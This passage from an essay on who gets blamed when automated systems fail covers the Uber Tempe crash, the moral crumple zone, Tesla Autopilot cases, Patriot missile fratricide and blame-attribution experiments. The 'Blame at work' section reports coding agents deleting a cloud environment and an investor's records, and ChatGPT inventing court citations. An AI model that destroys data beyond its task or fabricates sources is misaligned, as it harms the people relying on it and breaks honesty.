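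The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brakes both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, also tested the standard car on a track. It either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

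#### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the just under three minutes before the crash. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59.

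She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). This account was never tested at trial. If it is true, she was still breaking Uber's ban on phones and not watching the road, but reading an employer's messages is more forgivable than watching television.

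An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. Until 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was coming out of a bend, where even careful drivers may not look that far across the road. After that, Herzberg was in clear view under streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. In an earlier section, the estimated response time for the stopped van was 2.5 seconds, including a full second spent wondering whether the car would deal with the hazard. An operator who took that long here would have begun braking about 26 metres from Herzberg. With the grip police measured on that road, the car could have stopped in roughly 21 metres, leaving a thin margin of about 5 metres.

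#### What Uber was doing

Uber's self-driving division employed more than a thousand people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person's presence had also reminded the first to watch the road.

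The camera that recorded Vasquez was in place before the crash, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber knew that some operators used their phones and could have found out how many. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and in late 2017 Uber gave her an award for her performance.

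The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, all stemming from an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, though news reports often treat "probable cause" as a verdict.

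### One defendant

The prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and her office did not supply any later, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). We therefore cannot tell whether she thought Uber had done nothing criminal, or thought it had but doubted she could prove it against a corporation.

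In her letter she also asked for an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", because she thought the video of the collision probably gave a false picture of events. In the footage, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, which fits Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But when police repeated the approach at night, driving slowly, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (nearly 200 metres) away.

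Maricopa County prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The offence was "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

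Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing somebody to a substantial risk of death or injury, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The complaint against Ana is similar when she watches a film and nobody can be sure that paying attention would have prevented the injury. Both sides may have agreed to the plea bargain more because they feared losing at trial than for philosophical reasons, but the offence fits what Vasquez did.

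The case for blaming her is strong. She started streaming before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that shift can't explain it. She had trained for three weeks, including with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, and she knew the rule about phones. Nobody was hurrying her, and the brake worked.

Her best defence comes from the NTSB's analysis. The NTSB called one of her long looks downward "deliberate", but it also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Many people would pick up a phone after 73 uneventful trips, and Uber had already caught 18 operators using one. This reduces her fault but doesn't remove it, because people can resist a typical temptation. Most of Uber's operators may have done so, but this is unknown because nobody was checking.

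The case against Uber holds even if the case against its operator is strong. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg with nobody watching the road, and an attentive operator would probably have saved her with that system off. Each party neglected a precaution that would probably have been enough by itself, so neither is excused by the other's failure. It is harder to defend making only the operator appear in a criminal court. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. Those were real consequences, but a settlement is not a public finding that anyone did wrong.

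### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), before Vasquez was charged. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a crash.

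Elish developed the idea from *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a 2015 study she wrote with Tim Hwang about a century of lawsuits over autopilots. American courts continued to hold pilots responsible as autopilots took over more of the flying. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for instance, after a military plane on autopilot hit a private one, the court held that those in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a constant lookout. A federal rule still makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish concludes that control has spread among pilots, engineers and software, but responsibility still falls on the pilot.

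Her two main examples are an accident at a nuclear power station and a plane crash.

In 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water while trying to clear a blocked filter. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and other valves that should have been open had been closed since a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed the closed valves or the true water level. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

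Early headlines blamed human error for the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident, but also criticised the control room and the attitudes of the plant's management. The plant's filters had been giving trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix them.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back, as if he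 had made a mistake. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane.

The operators at Three Mile Island intervened when they should have left the pumps alone, and the Air France pilots had to take over from an autopilot that had switched itself off. Neither case was simply a failure to stop a machine, but both show that people may blame the nearest human whatever kind of mistake is made.

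#### Misplaced blame or incomplete blame

Part of Elish's definition of the moral crumple zone is that people misattribute responsibility to the operator. Her cases mostly support the weaker claim that people attributed too little responsibility to everyone else. An operator with limited control can still use it badly. Elish says that the operators at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" helped cause the accident and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

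Blame is misplaced only if the operator lacked a fair opportunity to do better. Her cases differ on this test. The control-room staff at Three Mile Island acted on false information that they had little means of correcting, so blaming them for the meltdown was largely a mistake. The Air France pilots had minutes to act and a plane that could still fly, but a warning sounded when they responded correctly. They deserve some blame, and the designers and trainers deserve much more than they got in the first headlines. Vasquez had a fair opportunity to do better on the night of the crash, but people left Uber out when they assigned blame.

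The best part of Elish's argument is that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If it hands over control in a confusing way and the pilot fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Similarly, Uber's software reported no faults on the Tempe trip. It lost track of Herzberg, waited a second and did not brake hard, all as designed, so anyone looking only for a part that had failed to do its job would have found Vasquez.

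That explains how an account can be incomplete even when nobody set out to blame the operator. A possible remedy is to ask what the designers assumed about the operator and whether that assumption was reasonable. The NTSB asked this about the Tempe crash, and it devoted far more of its findings to Uber's failings than to Vasquez's.

Elish also describes a case in which nobody blamed the operators. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its screen showed that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians gave it again. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not see the fault and partly because the story reached the public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had found the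 cause. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. If Elish is right about the timing, operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first weeks, before anyone has read the data.

### Two Teslas

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. Two drivers who didn't were involved in fatal crashes in 2019, and they faced very different legal consequences.

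In Gardena, near Los Angeles, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appears to have been the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car, Krisher and Dazio (2022) wrote. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him probation, with conditions that included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service.

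In December 2023 a judge ordered Aziz Riad to pay $23,000 in restitution. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled more than two million cars that same week to fix a defective system for making sure that drivers on Autopilot pay attention. The recall is evidence that Tesla's safeguards were too weak, but it doesn't clear Aziz Riad, because a driver who looks at the road can see that the car is leaving a freeway without slowing down. Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought that both Tesla and the driver deserved harsher treatment, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). Her view is at least consistent, but a criminal case against the driver alone could not punish Tesla.

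The second crash led to a civil trial. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo. The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025). They then took Tesla to court.

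Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash by driving while distracted and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. It also argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the car's own braking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's usual strategy in such cases. That strategy had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. But in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to end this case early. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she did not think McGee's admission of unsafe driving automatically made him solely responsible, especially since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in the car's touchscreen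 manual.

In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's name and marketing misled McGee about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal remained undecided in early December.

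The punitive damages are the most contested part. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which sided with Tesla, argues that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury did find that, but the finding doesn't settle whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish. A driver's moment of carelessness can contribute more to a crash than a company's bad decision does and still be more forgivable.

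Whatever the appeal court decides, the jury held the driver mostly responsible and still held Tesla liable for its share, which neither criminal case could do. McGee bent down for his phone much as Vasquez did, but nobody at the trial had to pretend he was blameless to hold Tesla liable.

### The Patriot crews

Operators are not always blamed, as the cases of two American Patriot missile crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show. The Patriot is an air-defence system that can track, classify and fire on targets largely by itself. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April, another shot down an American navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

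The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. It found that the plane's electronic identification signal probably wasn't working, and that the battery lacked some of the equipment it needed to check with other units. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms.

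The crew had a minute in which they could have held their fire, far longer than Vasquez had and one of the longer warning times of any operator described here. Yet the British findings dealt mainly with the classification rules, training, rules of engagement and identification equipment. No court martial of the crew is publicly known.

The navy pilot's death shows how an operator can cause a weapon to fire without meaning to. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false track of an incoming missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

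In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, pointed out that during the invasion the batteries had dealt with nine enemy ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. This is the same rare-alarm problem, with friendly planes in place of normal drone flights. The people who designed the procedures could see it much more easily than a crew with a minute to decide.

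The comparison with Tempe suggests that people judge operators more by their conduct than by how much time they had. The Patriot crew were at their posts, doing what the US Army had taught them, whereas Vasquez was looking at something she shouldn't have been. That is a defensible way to judge, but the army may also have had a self-interested reason not to punish the crew. It employed them, wrote their orders and had the power to discipline them, so punishing them would have drawn attention to its own training.

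### Blame at work

People who supervise software agents can be blamed for failures, though most will never face a manslaughter charge. In December 2025, Amazon had a 13-hour outage after its coding tool Kiro deleted a cloud environment. The outage became public when the *Financial Times* reported it in February 2026. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account, saying that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

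Amazon has a point, because permissions are a human decision, and nobody should give an agent the power to delete a live service without thinking about it. But "user error" covers both an engineer who types a command to delete an environment and one who trusts an agent with a task and too much access, and who may never have considered deletion. The phrase also leaves open who allowed the engineer to have those permissions. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review such access, and this change to everybody's rules suggests it didn't think one careless user was the whole problem.

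Replit responded differently when its coding agent deleted an investor's records in July 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. He could have blamed the user, who had given an experimental agent access to data he cared about. But the user was a paying customer with a large following, whereas the Amazon engineer was an employee whom the public never heard from. This difference probably influenced how the companies responded, but two cases can't establish that it was the deciding factor.

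Chatbots provide a better example than agents of workplace blame that looks fair. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow filed two motions that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added the citations, and the other two had put their names to the motions without checking. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about this risk.

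Unlike Ana, those lawyers had time, could look up a case in a minute or two, had been trained to do so, and were free to leave the citations out. The judge also held others responsible besides the person who had used the chatbot. Blame for AI mistakes at work would be much fairer if it usually followed this pattern.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Warning time | State of the switch | Operator's conduct | Who faced sanctions |
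|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Crew could hold fire | Trusted the classification, as trained | Nobody publicly known |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Over four minutes | Autopilot had already disconnected | Raised the nose in a stall | Pilots died in the crash |
| Tempe, 2018 | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | Worked | Looking down, with a show streaming | Operator: probation. Uber: no charges |
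| Key Largo, 2019 | Not established | Worked | Reaching for a phone | Tesla: $243 million, under appeal. Driver: settled |
| Gardena, 2019 | Not established | Worked | Never braked | Driver: probation and restitution |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not public | Broad permissions bypassed approval | Gave the agent too much access | Nobody publicly known |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, 2025 | No emergency | Could delete any citation | Didn't check | Three lawyers |

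Operators took the blame in about half of these cases, but that doesn't show how often operators are blamed in general, because the cases are famous partly for how people assigned the blame. Aziz Riad's crash drew national attention when the charges against him came to light, just over two years after it happened. Elish chose her examples to illustrate an idea, which is reasonable but makes them useless for estimating a rate.

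News coverage can make punishment look much more common than it is. Suppose, as a made-up example, that operators don't stop 1,000 harmful failures in a year and 100 of the operators are penalized. Newspapers cover 20 of the failures, 15 of them because somebody is in court. A reader would think operators are punished in 75% of cases, when the real figure is 10%.

Known cases can also understate blame, because much of it never becomes public. Uber dismissed nine operators for using their phones, and this became public only because a colleague's car killed someone and the NTSB asked for the records. Lawsuits against Tesla over crashes have often ended in dismissal or a private settlement. When an operator brakes in time, there is no victim, so successful interventions are not counted.

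Finding the real rate would require a list of incidents that includes unpublicized ones, and information about what happened to each operator. The reports and staff records that the proposed FAA rule would require could supply such a list for delivery drones, but they wouldn't show which operators lost their jobs.

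## Whom do people blame, and does an off switch change their judgment?

Real cases differ in too many ways to show why people blamed the operator. Vasquez had a working brake, but she was also streaming a television show, and her employer had no safety plan. Psychologists therefore write a short story about an accident, change one detail and give each version to different people, who rate how much blame each party deserves, often from 0 to 100. If the ratings differ consistently, the changed detail is probably the reason. Most participants are online volunteers who receive a small payment and know that the story is made up.

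### Two drivers who make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a standby driver who watches and can override the main one. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the most important story, both drivers make a mistake: the main driver heads for a pedestrian, the standby driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

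The scores in both studies, out of 100, average people's answers about blame and about who caused the death. In the first study, with 786 people, a machine that drove scored 68 when a second machine was on standby and 57 when a human was, although it had done the same thing in both cases. In the second study, a car scored 76 when it had no human driver at all and 60 when it had a human on standby. So adding a person who fails to help makes the machine look less guilty, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. When a human and a machine both erred, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine in both studies.

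People weren't lenient towards machines in every story. In another one, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver steered into the pedestrian. The driver who made the mistake scored about 60 points more than the other, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

The main result held in the same direction in all five studies, but its size varied a lot. When Awad and colleagues presented the story as a newspaper article to 375 people, the human's blame score was 11 points higher than the machine's. When they repeated this with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the difference was 2.6 points. They worry that juries will be too easy on carmakers. The national sample gives that worry some support, since 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, but such a small difference probably wouldn't decide many trials.

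### The same person, with and without a switch

Adding a standby human to a scenario introduces both a person and a way to override the machine, so their effects on blame have to be separated. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, did this by comparing scenarios with and without a manual mode, keeping a person in both. They found that people blame the human more when the machine has a manual mode, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it.

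In one of the experiments Dinerstein (2024) describes in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a self-driving car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and badly hurts two people. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen to let it drive. The second group condemned the owner more. Arnestad and colleagues got similar results with stories about a surgical robot, a program that reads X-rays and a program that picks investments.

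The manual mode also lowered people's ratings of the manufacturer's liability, so in these stories it shifted some of the blame to the owner. People still rated the manufacturer as more liable than the owner.

A further experiment, with 454 Americans, examined the reason. When the car had a manual mode, people saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine the owner acting differently. It is probably easier to imagine the owner taking the wheel than to work out whether the owner could have done so in time.

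On a more charitable reading, participants may have blamed the owner for choosing not to drive, since a manual mode lets the owner drive from the start as well as grab the wheel in an emergency. That blame would be a form of derivative responsibility and would not depend on reaction times. But the car in the story was safer than a human driver, so letting it drive was the careful choice, and it is hard to see what the owner did wrong.

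*Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (McManus and Rutchick, 2018) compared how much people blame the owner of a self-driving car and the driver of an ordinary car for a crash that must kill either the person in the car or two construction workers. If the self-driving car was in full control, people blamed its owner less than the ordinary driver, unless the owner had programmed it himself. If the owner could have overridden the car but didn't, they blamed him about as much as the ordinary driver. They blamed him more if he did override the car. However, somebody had to die in this story, whereas most operators face a harm that someone could in principle have prevented.

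#### In the loop or on the loop

People seem to blame an operator in the loop about as much as one on the loop. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports a study in which 260 people read about a hospital system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They held the nurse who operated it about equally responsible whether she had to authorise its decisions (in the loop) or could only step in (on the loop). Their ratings changed sharply when she was out of the loop, presumably because she had no way to help.

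A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the system's design. In the good version, the system responded to the considerations that mattered to the people in charge, and somebody understood how it behaved. When the design was bad, people blamed the hospital's board and IT staff more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. The increase was modest, with design quality accounting for roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of the board and IT staff. An operator who proves that her employer bought a bad system may therefore increase the blame on her employer without reducing her own.

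#### Telling the driver to watch

Another pair of experiments, with 310 and 260 people, varied the driver's instructions in a story based on the Tempe crash. Kate, a test driver, is looking at her phone when her self-driving car kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. Overall, people held Kate more responsible than the company. In the first experiment, when the company had said that a driver must watch at all times, Kate scored 74 for responsibility and the company 52. When it had said that constant oversight was unnecessary, she scored 61 and the company 64, a difference that could be due to chance.

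The 61 is still surprising, because in that version nobody had asked Kate to watch the road all the time. People still blamed the company when it did require her to watch. In the second experiment, its blame averaged 58 in that case, compared with 34 when the self-driving mode was off and she was driving.

In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick gave participants stories about drivers and soldiers. The less involved the driver or soldier was in the harm, the less participants blamed them and the more they blamed manufacturers and technology executives. But even when a car was fully automated, 37.4 per cent of a group of undergraduates in *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019) still blamed the driver.

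### When people know that the driver could do little

If people blame operators because they overestimate what an operator can do, they should blame an operator less once they realise that she couldn't do much. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested this with 250 people, 12 of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Everyone read about Robyn, whose car has driven itself successfully for a long time. The car encounters a situation it can't handle and prompts her to take over immediately. She fails to, and it crashes.

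Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying full attention, looking for a podcast for a few seconds, thinking about dinner for a few seconds, reading the news for several minutes, or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants then rated how aware she was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over, and rated a distracted Robyn as less aware and less able to avoid the crash. But how able they thought she was had no significant effect on how responsible they held her. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower, and didn't shift blame towards either when she was less able to act. They also judged her about equally harshly whether her mind had wandered or she had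 deliberately done something distracting. Greenberg would treat these two cases very differently, because he wouldn't blame a person for a lapse that shows no ill will or lack of concern.

Beckers and colleagues found no significant effect, but their margin of error means a 20-point drop in perceived ability could still lower Robyn's responsibility by up to about 5 points. The experiment also did not test the effect of having a switch, because she could override the car in every version.

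The participants also had some grounds for blaming the driver, Robyn. When she reads the news for several minutes, her own choice makes her less able to respond, so her inability is a poor excuse. Many participants reasoned this way, writing that she had chosen to use such a car and should have supervised it. That reasoning fails when Robyn is paying full attention, because she did what the car's maker asked, got a sudden request and was too late. Participants blamed her less in this case than when she was distracted, but she was still the main target of blame.

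Other researchers have found people more willing to make allowances. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, studied blame for a wrong AI classification in a high-risk decision. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the error and could have done so. They also blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake. Perhaps people more easily notice the limits of their own abilities than those of a stranger in a story.

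People seem to blame operators harshly partly because they don't understand handovers. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Avery ran experiments on a car crash and on a racially biased bail decision that a person made with an algorithm's help. When a machine handed over to a human, people placed most of the fault on the human, even if she was in such a bad position that she probably couldn't have met any legal standard of care, but they divided the fault equally when a human handed over to another human. Avery calls this difference "fumble bias". In a final study, teaching people about handovers seemed to correct it partially, which suggests that some of the blame came from a factual mistake about what people can do rather than a firm moral conviction that operators must answer for everything.

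### When the machine gets more of the blame

In other experiments, people blame the machine more. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compares accidents involving a self-driving car with identical accidents involving a human driver. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more. In the sixth, they blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up traced this to how far a human driver could have foreseen the incident. People seem to judge each kind of driver by what they think it does well. They may expect a computer to react instantly but excuse it for missing a subtle sign that a person would have noticed.

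Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite work by Franklin and others, who also found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested.

In a third set of experiments, reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and to the same degree whether it was the human or the machine. When they blamed one party more, they blamed the other less.

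These results contradict the idea that people always prefer to blame a human, but not Awad and colleagues' main finding, because they concern different relationships between human and machine. A self-driving car and an ordinary driver on separate roads are alternatives for the same job, and Meier and colleagues' human and machine work side by side. An operator is responsible for watching the machine. People seem to blame her because of that responsibility, since they can always say she should have corrected the machine's mistake but rarely expect the machine to make up for hers.

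This explanation fits most of the evidence but not all of it. Awad and colleagues also tested a car in which a human drove and the machine was on standby. When both erred, people still blamed the machine less than the human, even though the machine's job was to watch.

### How operators judge themselves

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ana's job. In it, 274 people acted as operators, and each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble. When the video ended, the person had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

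After the tenth flight ended in a crash, participants rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for it. Those left with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference among people with two, four and six options, so having a choice seems to matter more than the number of options.

It's less clear whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer didn't differ between groups. In the results section, ratings of the developer didn't differ either, but ratings of the AI differed significantly between people with one option and people with six.

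Faas and colleagues rigged the tenth flight so that every action led to a crash. Participants with six options could no more save the drone than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but on that flight the choice only seemed meaningful. Similarly, an unusable manual mode leads people to hold somebody else more responsible.

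An operator's feeling of guilt is therefore weak evidence that she was at fault. If Ana tells an investigator that she should have stopped the drone, she may be remembering a real chance that she missed, or only that there was a button. The investigator should check the log before treating her remark as a confession. The experiment is a limited guide to real operators because the participants were beginners, the drone was simulated and nobody could get hurt. When someone has been injured, real operators might feel responsible even if they had no choice at all.

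#### Sharing the work with a machine

People also hold a human more responsible when the human's partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

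This held when participants imagined being the human. In the last study, they rated their own responsibility at 45 with a human partner and 56 with an AI partner. Other participants, who read about somebody else working with the AI, rated that person's responsibility at 64. So people accept extra responsibility for a machine's mistakes, but not as much as others would assign to them. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, which helped explain the effect. They didn't register their analyses in advance, which would have helped guard against picking the most flattering ones afterwards.

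Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports an apparently opposite result. People who performed a task alongside a virtual agent that could act felt less responsible for the outcome, although their brain activity showed that they were tracking their own actions more closely. Both findings can be true, because a person may feel less responsible with a partner than alone and still feel more responsible with an AI partner than with a human one. The experiments also measured different things, since Nyilasy and colleagues' participants only imagined the work.

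### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Some people blame the machine itself, which can't pay compensation or go to prison. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that blame goes when people can't assign it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to harm. In one case, an AI system deleted important business data. Each juror divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

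In the first round, 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them show what could happen next. All three began with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second spread it in proportion to the blame each party already had. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also took 10 points off the company.

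Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The first measure counts any noticeable part of that share that the company doesn't absorb, so the second and third jurors both leaked blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73 per cent), going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. The second measure counts only blame beyond a proportional split, so only the third juror leaked blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent), going to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3.

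The 73 per cent figure shows a mistake only if the company ought to take on all of the AI's fault, which is a moral and legal position that the experiment didn't test. It is hard to call the second juror's split biased. The 27 per cent is better evidence that some people respond to the AI's removal by blaming an individual more. The "user" in these cases had given the AI a task or a prompt, so the figures apply more directly to a programmer who sets an agent to work than to Ana, who only watches.

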